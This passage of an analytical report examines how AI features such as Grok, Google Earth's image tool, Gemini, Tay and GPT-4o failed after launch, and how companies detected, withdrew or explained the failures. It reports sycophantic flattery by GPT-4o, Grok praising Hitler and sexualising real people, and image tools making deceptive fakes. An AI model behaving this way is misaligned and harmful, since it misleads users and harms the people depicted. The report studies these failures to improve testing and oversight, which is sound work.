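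On 9 January 2026, X imposed its first broad restriction, limiting image generation on the network to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but did not make the pictures more acceptable. On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users.

Grok's sexualised pictures of children broke the rules of its maker, xAI, and were plainly a malfunction. The pictures of adults are harder to classify. The rules also banned pornographic likenesses of real people, but many of the edits went no further than swimwear, and in those cases Grok was following instructions. 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photos down to their underwear on request. As with Bing Chat, the warning was public months before the launch that made the behaviour notorious,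 and this time it had appeared in the press.

Google said that its Google Earth tool had malfunctioned and that some images appeared to violate its policies, and it promised stronger guardrails. Calling this a malfunction had some basis, because Google had also said that it prevented images on harmful topics. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that NPR journalists easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol complex. The researcher Henk van Ess tried several scenes, including a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and told NPR that "nothing was refused". In tests described by The Straits Times, the news agency AFP produced fake images of an explosion in Paris and a nuclear site in Iran.

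But many critics objected to the whole idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* treats the feature itself as the problem. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer project that verifies images of conflicts, said that spreading false information might be its only practical use. Better filters would not have satisfied these critics, and it's doubtful how much filters could achieve. In the launch post, Horowitz had suggested adding a photorealistic cabin to an empty lot. Adding a barracks to an empty lot near a border is the same operation, and the request doesn't show whether the user is a novelist or a propagandist. GeoConfirmed had already seen people relabel buildings as schools. A filter might block pictures of burning capitals but let through less dramatic fakes that are more likely to deceive an analyst.

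As further defences, Google watermarked the generated images and did not show them to other people in the main Google Earth view, Schenck reports. But the watermark is invisible, so someone who saw a screenshot on social media would have to suspect it was fake and then check it with another tool. Keeping the fakes out of the main view protected Google's map but did little for people who saw them elsewhere.

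Google removed the tool within about 30 hours. Android Authority (2026) reported the launch at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on 30 July, and NPR had reported the removal by 2:15 p.m. the next day. Bonifacic (2026), in *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*, reports that the tool lasted less than a day.

### Which failures could tests have caught?

Offline evaluation works well for malfunctions that are visible in a single output. A few requests for historical scenes would have revealed Gemini's problem in minutes, as would one request for a burning building in Google Earth. Evan Hill, a visual investigator at The Washington Post, publicly wondered whether and how Google had tried to provoke abuse of the tool before release. Prepared prompts could also have shown what Grok would do with a photo of a clothed woman, but for the test to flag a problem, X would first have had to decide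 that a picture of a real woman in a bikini she never wore was a failure.

Recommendation features need a different kind of test, because the fault often lies in how often something appears and to whom. Facebook could have had the new software choose topics privately for a month while editors still ran the public list, then reviewed every story that the software accepted and the editors rejected. At the rate of false stories found in The Washington Post's audit, a month would have produced about ten. Ingram reports that a former member of the Trending team told the newspaper the failures were "beyond predictable" for anyone who had spent time with the product and not only its code. The Reels case is less certain because Meta has not explained the error. Counting the restricted videos being recommended might have caught it within minutes, but only after some users had seen them.

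Testing image quality would not have revealed the problem with Meta's photo tool, because a convincing likeness would have scored highly. An A/B test, which gives a random share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of the rest, could have misled Meta. It would have measured how much people used the tool, but the people in the pictures were not notified and so would have had no reason to behave differently. To find the problem, Meta would have had to ask the owners of public accounts whether strangers could use their faces. For the public feed in the Meta AI app, it could have asked trial users who they thought would see their posts.

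## How quickly companies withdrew or repaired failing features

News reports about a failed launch often give a single figure for how long the feature lasted. PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026) reported that Meta's Instagram photo tool lasted three days. That figure combines the time outsiders took to object with the time Meta took to act.

### Thirteen features compared

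The table separates those times, in days, for 13 features from the previous three sections. It leaves out America.gov, because people can disagree about which event was the failure, and the AI toys, because most of their launch dates are unknown. Where a date is uncertain, the table gives a range.

| Feature | Launch to first public report | Report to first mitigation | Report to rollback or withdrawal |
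|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Galactica (demo) | About 1 | None known | About 1 |
| Google Earth's image tool | 0 | None | 1 |
| Meta's Instagram photo tool | 0–2 | None | 1–3 |
| Gemini's pictures of people | About 19 | None before withdrawal | About 2 |
| Apple's notification summaries | 24 | None before withdrawal | 67 |
| Bing Chat | About 6 | About 4 | None |
| Meta AI app's public feed | Up to about 47 | A few | None in response |
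| AI Overviews | 6–17 | 0–11 | None |
| Grok's image editing on X | A few | About 7–14 | None |
| New York City's business chatbot | 150–180 | Up to about 32 | Planned after about 650 |
| ChatGPT for Teens | 0–1 | None reported by day 49 | None reported by day 49 |
| Washington Post podcasts | 1 | None reported that month | None reported that month |

The median time from launch to first public report was a few days, with a range from the same day to about six months. Six companies or agencies mitigated the failure; the median delay was between two and eight days, and the longest was about a month. For the six withdrawals, the median delay was between one and two days, with a range of one to 67 days.

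That last median covers only the features that companies withdrew. Most of the 13 stayed up, so the group as a whole has no median time to withdrawal. If New York had shut down its chatbot as soon as the mayor announced the plan to do so in January 2026, it would have been the seventh withdrawal of 13, and the median for the whole group would have been about 22 months. A fairer measure is the time until each feature was first withdrawn or repaired. Its median is between two and five days, counting features with no reported action as not yet acted on.

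Even that probably overstates how fast companies usually are, because these cases are famous and a quick reversal helps make a case famous. A feature withdrawn overnight is a better story than one fixed eight months later. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* points out that silence and delay rarely produce a news article at all. A list of well-known failures will also miss quiet repairs, some of which may have been very fast.

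Withdrawal also tends to be much faster than repair. Google took six months to begin restoring Gemini's pictures of people, and Apple took about as long to return news summaries to a test version of its software. Schenck reports that Google plans to restore image generation in Google Earth once it has stricter guardrails. Some pauses are short. After finding errors in many of its AI-written articles, the technology site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write them, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

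The table excludes failures in established features at Facebook, Microsoft and Instagram because their timing has little to do with a launch.

### What makes a reversal fast or slow

Where the software runs affects how quickly a company can switch it off. Google could remove the image button from Google Earth for every web user at once. Apple's summaries ran on people's phones, so Apple had to change the phone software, test it and wait for users to install it. But most of Apple's 67 days passed earlier, while it was deciding what to do. Less than two weeks separated the test version with the suspension from its general release. Physical products are harder to recall. AI toys that had already been sold kept working after Amazon stopped selling them, and recalls of medical devices can stay open for a long time.

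A company can also move faster if it has an earlier version ready to restore. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined serious incidents at Microsoft and found that engineers resolved 15.2% of them with a rollback. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers fixed only 7.6% by changing code, because writing, testing and releasing a correction takes longer. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version within days.

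A company can usually remove a new feature and return to the product as it was before. Google Earth, for example, had worked for two decades without an image generator. A stand-alone chatbot like New York's is harder to withdraw because no product remains without it. Facebook could not easily return to the earlier version of its Trending list, which had depended on 26 contractors the company had just dismissed.

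A striking image makes people notice a failure sooner, but it seems to have less influence on what the company then does. Companies quickly reversed course on Tay, Gemini's pictures and the Google Earth tool, whose failures all showed up in screenshots, and Google specifically mentioned shared screenshots in its statement about Google Earth. But Apple's false headlines were just as easy to capture, and they continued for two months. Bing Chat and AI Overviews also produced plenty of screenshots, and Microsoft and Google kept both products running.

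Disputing a fault can delay a feature's withdrawal or repair, though sometimes only by hours. According to The Straits Times, Google at first defended its Google Earth tool by pointing critics on X to the watermarks and linking to a policy that tells users not to mislead people. It withdrew the tool soon afterwards. Meta conceded more quickly that it had "missed the mark", The Straits Times reported. OpenAI questioned how testers had checked ChatGPT's alerts to parents, and no repair had been reported seven weeks after the launch.

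A regulator can prompt a company to withdraw a product even when the company denies breaking the law. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done about the problems. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* recounts that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy while maintaining that it complied with European data law. OpenAI restored the service that spring, after fixing several of the violations.

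Money probably matters as well, but these cases can't show how much. The features that companies withdrew were mostly demos, experiments or optional extras, and none was a main source of income. Google kept AI Overviews, which appear at the top of its most important product, and Microsoft kept Bing Chat, which it was using to challenge Google in search. When X first restricted Grok's image editing, it kept the tool available to paying users. New York's chatbot is a counterexample, since it earned nothing but stayed online for years. The mayor had publicly defended it, which may have made it just as hard to withdraw.

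These influences overlap too much to separate using 13 cases. The Google Earth tool ran on Google's servers, was easy to remove, failed publicly and brought in little obvious revenue. Any of these could explain why it lasted only a day.

### What the databases record about responses

The databases cover far more cases but include much less about what companies did. *From Incidents to Insights* analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. Editors had tagged a response for only 48 of the incidents. They began tagging responses in 2023, but even among incidents added since then, 5.8% had a tagged response.

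The tag was meant to mark public acknowledgements by whoever built or ran the system. Of the 163 reports with the tag, only five were official statements that a company volunteered, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay. Most of the others quoted companies' replies to journalists or described how victims, schools and lawmakers reacted.

Organisations seem to have responded more substantially when someone with power put pressure on them. The researchers looked at seven incidents that drew a response, where users were harmed and the same organisation had built and run the system. In three, authorities held the organisation to account, partly under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly slight, ranging from issuing a statement to temporarily removing a feature. Lawsuits had an effect similar to that of the authorities' action on some organisations that used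 other firms' AI.

Harmed organisations may also get a stronger response from companies than harmed individuals do. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay abused users, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when its AI harmed another organisation. This evidence is tentative and rests on very few incidents. Apple's conduct is consistent with it, since Apple acted after the BBC complained but not after a journalist's earlier post.

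The researchers consider temporarily removing a feature a slight response. This makes sense if the aim is to hold companies responsible, because removal doesn't explain the failure or compensate anyone. But it may be the response that matters most to the next person who would have used the feature.

Another of their findings, that an obvious culprit seems to make a response less likely, is weaker than it looks. Organisations that both built and ran the system account for 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response. However, 29% of the incidents with a response had no known developer or operator. Most of those involved deepfakes, and the "responses" came from other people. Without the incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible, the two shares are about 50% and 46%, so most of the gap disappears.

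A year later, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* used a language model to extract responses from one news article for each of its 9,705 entries. It found a response in 1,136 of the 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, or 95%, compared with 5% in the earlier study. The figure was higher because the later study counted anything that anyone did or promised after the incident, including arrests, lawsuits and sometimes general safety advice to readers, not because companies had become more responsive.

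Between 19.5% and 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the database, mentioned a restriction or withdrawal, which is roughly 14% to 18% of all 9,705 entries. Denials appeared in 3.3% to 4.4% of the classified entries, and legal or regulatory action in 33.5% to 44.6%. These figures reflect press reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a lawsuit than about an engineer changing a filter.

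The figure for restrictions could be too low because it is based on the first article linked to each incident, which often appears before the company has decided what to do. The first article about Apple's false Netanyahu alert, for example, could not have mentioned the suspension two months later. The figure could also be too high because the model counted fairly mild changes as restrictions, such as ChatGPT's reminders to take a break. It also gave the label to a case in which ChatGPT had falsely called a Norwegian man a murderer, because the article mentioned Apple's suspension of its news summaries.

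Neither study measured how long companies took to respond. To do that, researchers would have to follow each incident through later articles and record both when the company said it would act and when it did.

### Time to notice and time to act

Apple took months to suspend its feature, even though the errors surfaced within weeks. New York City strengthened its warnings within weeks of learning about errors, but those errors had taken months to surface. A company that is slow to act on known errors needs someone with the authority and willingness to switch a feature off, while one that is slow to discover errors needs better ways of finding them.

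Public dates can't show when staff first knew. Chen and colleagues had a better view, because they used Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. This is the analysis in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents. In Microsoft's other cloud services, they reported only 13.7%. Generative AI incidents also took about 70% longer to mitigate on average. (Microsoft does not disclose the actual times.)

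The two delays are connected, since engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, partly because its alert often came with diagnostic data and a link to instructions. Incidents that people reported were also more likely to go to the wrong team first. However, making monitors more sensitive can cause more false alarms. In the generative AI services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services, and engineers had to investigate those too.

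Most of these incidents were unlike the failures in the table. Among the serious ones, 85.5% involved slow or unavailable services or failed deployments, and 14.5% involved bad output. A monitor can measure whether a server answers within two seconds much more easily than whether the answer is true, and users were often the ones who reported bad answers. The share that people noticed first is therefore probably higher than 38.3% for launch failures.

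*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public failures of this more serious kind, using court documents, regulatory filings, company accounts and press reports. In 19 cases (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and someone found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The median time to detection was 72 hours.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share with no alert | Median time to detection |
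|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as outdated source material | 10 | 40% | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 62% | 3 days |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced model change | 4 | 50% | 5 days |
| Evaluation, where the tests themselves were at fault | 5 | 100% | 30 days |

The order is plausible, since a crashed server is easier to notice than a faulty test. The exact figures deserve little weight because the set is small and hand-picked, and a single author labelled it. A second person checked 20 incidents and agreed every time, but only on the type of failure, so the agreement doesn't support the 53%. Evaluation failures are silent by definition in this scheme, and without them the share of silent failures falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. One of the 36 incidents is the British Post Office's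 Horizon scandal, which involved ordinary accounting software rather than AI.

The median detection time of three days also conflicts with one of the paper's definitions. Bajaj at first describes silent failures as those discovered only after weeks or months, but the median could not be three days if more than half the incidents had taken that long. In practice, "silent" must mean that no alert fired, however quickly a person noticed the failure.

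The larger problem is that failures which monitors catch in time seldom reach a court or a newspaper, so public incidents overrepresent the failures that alarms missed. The 53% figure shows that alarms missed many of the failures that went badly wrong in public, but not what share of all failures they miss.

### What a fast withdrawal shows

Stan says big technology companies reflexively put generative AI into every product and ship it fast. On that view, withdrawing a feature within days is evidence that the company released it too early. A more sympathetic observer could reply that no test finds every problem, and that a careful company needs to be able to switch a feature off quickly.

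Praise for a fast withdrawal and criticism of an early launch can both be right about the same feature, because they concern different decisions. A fast withdrawal is good evidence that the company could turn the feature off and that managers were willing to do so. Whether the launch was too early depends on what the company knew beforehand or could easily have found out.

Quickly removing the Google Earth tool was a good safeguard because it limited how many fakes people could make, although Google could not recall those already shared. But the launch was premature, since Google's own staff could easily have made the pictures that led to the removal beforehand. The Straits Times reports that the tool would even produce an image of a suspicious warehouse full of vans in Georgia, a state that Donald Trump has falsely accused of widespread election fraud. Microsoft's quick withdrawal of Tay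 is weaker evidence of carelessness, because the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse and overlooked one.

If every withdrawal is treated as proof of recklessness, companies may also try to avoid humiliating headlines by quietly adding a filter and hoping it works, rather than switching a feature off. The Washington Post released its podcasts after they had failed most of its internal tests and kept them running, so a count of withdrawn features would make it look more careful than Google.

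## What companies' own accounts say their tests missed

Whether a company released something too early depends on what its tests had shown, and outsiders rarely see those results. The main exception is when a company publishes a post-mortem explaining what failed, why, and what it will change. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all published post-mortems in 2025, and Anthropic published another in April 2026. These cover updates to products already in use, not launches, and include the date each fault went live, which incident databases usually lack.

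### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. An update that month made its default model, GPT-4o, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that when a user jokingly proposed a cafe for soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea "has potential".

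When OpenAI trains a model with reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's software rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

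An example with invented figures shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer higher than a flattering one, users prefer the flattering one, and either change alone raises the weight of users' approval from zero to 20%.

| Answer | Main signal | Users' approval | Rating with one change (20% approval) | Rating with both (40% approval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
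| Honest | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Training starts to reward flattery only when both changes are made. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, so testing that change by itself reveals no problem.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with users seeking help to do harm, so a model that praised a bad business plan would pass them. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, in which users seemed to like the new version.

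The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more approval from users, so the fault was likely to look like an improvement in a test that measured approval.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

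Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff chat with the new model in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Four employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version daily. If the employees are right, OpenAI's managers had a more specific warning than the company's account suggests, and they chose between that warning and a measure of repeat use.

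After the release, events moved quickly:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, and completed it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** Late at night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This was the first mitigation.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The model that OpenAI rolled back to had the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored its late-March version, known internally as GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman had been receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

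So the behaviour began before the update that drew public attention to it, and some of it continued after the rollback. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The update lasted five days, so it cannot explain all of these cases. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. A database entry that ended on 29 April 2025 would include the public embarrassment but leave out much of the possible harm.

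### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not mention the testers' doubts. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's second account, had found the first one "relatively thin" and welcomed the detail of the second. On 2 May, in that longer account, OpenAI promised to:

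- test for sycophancy before release
- let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if A/B tests look good
- give more weight to staff who try the model by hand
- sometimes let volunteers try an update early
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its rules for behaviour
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

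The sycophancy test is the best documented of these. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives results from conversations resembling real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main version of its successor, GPT-5, scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. Still, the drop was large and appeared in real conversations as well as prepared ones.

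In October 2025, OpenAI published results from new evaluations, including one of emotional reliance on the chatbot. Before releasing a later model, it also tried replaying past conversations.

A published score shows that a company ran a test, but not whether a bad result would have stopped the release. That depends on how managers weigh safety against growth, and OpenAI was still under pressure to grow. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

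### Grok's old instructions

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok spent hours praising Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave advice on breaking into a user's home. xAI blamed an update from about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update changed code that prepared posts for the chatbot and accidentally added a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies on X.

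xAI found the harmful lines through experiments that included removing instructions to see what changed. It blamed three. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they made an extremist post something for Grok to imitate. The language model itself had not changed, so testing the model alone would have found nothing.

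It is unclear what review this update received. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the company conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok, according to Jewish Insider. If xAI ran those evaluations on this update, they missed behaviour that X users noticed within hours. It is more likely that xAI did not run them, because Lim called the change an "unintended update" and the company would not have tested a change it did not know it was making.

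Grok had already failed in May 2025, when it brought up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented," the company said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. After the July failure, lawmakers asked xAI in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) what those checks were, and whether it had followed a different process for its updates in May and July.

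xAI also began publishing Grok's instructions in May so that the public could review changes, Newsday reported. This would probably not have revealed the July fault in advance. The old lines came in through other code, so the instructions that Grok received were no longer the ones xAI intended it to have. A reviewer needs to see the complete text that reaches the model, including whatever other software adds to it.

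Some of xAI's critics suspected a different cause. Fortune (2025) reported that shortly before the outburst, xAI had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views if they were substantiated. xAI's explanation did not mention this instruction. According to The Decoder, tests by The New York Times found that xAI's updates up to 11 July moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half the questions.

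The timing partly supports xAI's explanation, because the instruction about political incorrectness was in place by 6 July and the worst posts came after the update late on 7 July. According to The Decoder, xAI also kept a similar line in the revised instructions after its apology, so it evidently did not consider that line the main cause. But the deliberate and accidental instructions were both active on 8 July, and each may have strengthened the other's effect. Independent researchers could check this by running the July model with each set of instructions alone, with both, and with neither.

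### Claude's three faults in 2025

The faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 were much harder to see. Users had complained for weeks that its Claude models' answers were getting worse, but their complaints were inconsistent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work between servers. The share then grew, although nobody had changed the model, and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

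The second fault began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured some servers that use Google's AI chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious errors in code.

The third fault affected how the software chose each token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one from the most likely. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, but a bug in the software that translates code for Google's chips sometimes made that method drop the most likely token. A workaround added in December 2024 for a related problem had masked the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

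Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were describing. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad word early in an answer need not make the final answer wrong. Another is that rare faults barely change an average score. Suppose, for example, that misrouted requests were 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. Overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 1.6 points in the worst hour, when 16% were. On a test of 1,000 questions that a model usually gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points.

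For some users, though, the effect was large, because once the software had sent a conversation to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up messages there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. One person could get poor responses all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing, so users could give conflicting but accurate reports about Claude.

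Engineers also had trouble investigating the complaints. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when staff can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The company had no reliable way to match a rise in complaints to a recent technical change, so it did not immediately connect the surge on 29 August with that day's change to the servers. The fault in word choice also came and went depending on what else the software was doing, and sometimes on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the first bugs.

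Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, thought Anthropic had overlooked a simpler remedy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes his complaint about "the apparent absence of unit tests", which automatically check small pieces of code. A unit test could have compared the approximate method with an exact one, which takes much less work than judging whole answers. But the test might still have passed, because the fault appeared only under certain conditions.

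### Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic explained another period of complaints, this time about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping causes, but these were in the software around the model. Developers who accessed the models directly were not affected. Continuous server tests, the remedy promised in 2025, would therefore not necessarily have caught these problems.

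The first was a deliberate choice. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits for most tasks. The tests seem to have been right, but many users did not want to give up intelligence for speed. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find and change, but most people kept the new default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

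The second was a programming mistake. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning so it can see why it made a change to someone's code. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it also deleted reasoning after every later message, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

This mistake got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, which a quick test would not include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it, one of them running only inside the company. Many employees were using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, so their experience did not reliably match what customers saw. Finding the cause took more than a week.

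The third cause was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added on 16 April. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When engineers later used a broader set of evaluations and removed instructions one line at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic said it would have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and release changes more gradually if they might make Claude less capable.

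Taken together, the post-mortems give start and end dates for eight faults.

| Fault | Went live | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours |
| Claude Code's shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 days |
| Claude's stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
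| Claude's dropped words | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September, by model | 9–18 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, main fix | 30 days |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |

Most of the longest-lasting faults could not be recognised from a single answer. Claude Code's shorter answers are an exception, probably because Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it added the instruction. In the earlier chatbot cases, it was often impossible to tell whether a failure had started late or had only been discovered late. Here the start dates are known, and in most of the slow cases the delay was in discovering the failure.

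However, the table can't show that updates are especially risky. Engineers writing a post-mortem look for the change that caused a failure, so they will trace nearly every fault they explain to a change. They are less likely to write a post-mortem about a weakness that a model has always had.

### Five ways to miss a failure

These accounts describe at least five ways in which a fault can get past a company's tests.

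| Kind of miss | Clearest case | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the behaviour | GPT-4o's flattery | A test for sycophancy |
| Managers overruled a warning | The GPT-4o testers' doubts | Authority for testers to delay a release |
| Test conditions differed from use | Claude Code's lost reasoning | Staff using the public version, and sessions with long breaks |
| Staff tested the parts but not the whole | Claude's misrouted requests | Tests on the servers that customers use |
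| The change bypassed testing | Grok's instructions in May 2025 | Software that blocks any change without review |

More testing would have helped with only some of these failures. The Washington Post's managers had already overruled evidence that its podcast scripts were failing, so another round of tests probably wouldn't have changed their decision. A larger set of test questions would not have stopped the xAI employee who bypassed the review process. Google's year of trials for AI Overviews was less useful than its scale suggests because the public asked different questions after launch.

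A single failure can also involve several misses. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the main evidence of a problem was testers' impressions, which are easier to overrule than a number. Adding the test gave OpenAI a measure of flattery and made warnings about it harder to overrule. OpenAI still depends on people saying that a model feels wrong to catch unwelcome traits that nobody has thought to measure.

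Claude Code's reduced reasoning doesn't fit any of the five. Anthropic tested the change and got a broadly accurate result, but misjudged what its customers wanted. It might have prevented the complaints by asking some of them to choose between faster and better answers before changing everyone's default.

### How far to trust a company's explanation

Companies choose which failures to explain. Microsoft never fully explained Tay, and Meta never explained Instagram's violent videos. Nobody can estimate how common each kind of miss is from a few voluntary post-mortems. Faults with a clear technical cause may also be easier to write about than bad decisions, so overruled warnings may be more common than these accounts suggest.

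Admissions that make a company look worse deserve more trust than explanations that excuse it. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that it had released GPT-4o's update despite its testers' doubts, and the interviews by Hill and Valentino-DeVries largely confirmed that part of its account. The interviews contradicted OpenAI's account on the detail most convenient for the company, whether anyone had named the problem before release. xAI's description of the July failure as "a bug, plain and simple" came from its head of legal affairs in a reply to lawmakers, and there has been no comparable check of that description from inside the company.

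Anthropic has said in both its post-mortems that it never intentionally makes its models worse, in response to a common suspicion among users that companies quietly weaken models to save money. Yet in March 2026 it knowingly chose a default setting that gave slightly less intelligent results, and told users about it in the program. The statement is still defensible because the model itself was unchanged and users could switch back, but people who never changed the settings still got the slightly weaker results.

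Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 27 good ones. A manager who ignored an objection would usually be right, and one who always obeyed would hold back more than three good updates for every bad one. Obeying every objection could still be worthwhile if a bad update does enough harm and a delay does little. To judge whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable at the time, outsiders would need to know how often its testers had objected to earlier updates, and how those updates turned out.

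## Products whose release dates and failures are both on record

Company post-mortems give precise dates for faults but leave out launches that went well. For medical AI, US regulatory records include both. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, with the date of each decision, and keeps a separate database of recalls. By matching the two, researchers can count which devices were recalled and which were not, and calculate the hazard, which is the rate of recall at a given time after authorisation among devices not yet recalled.

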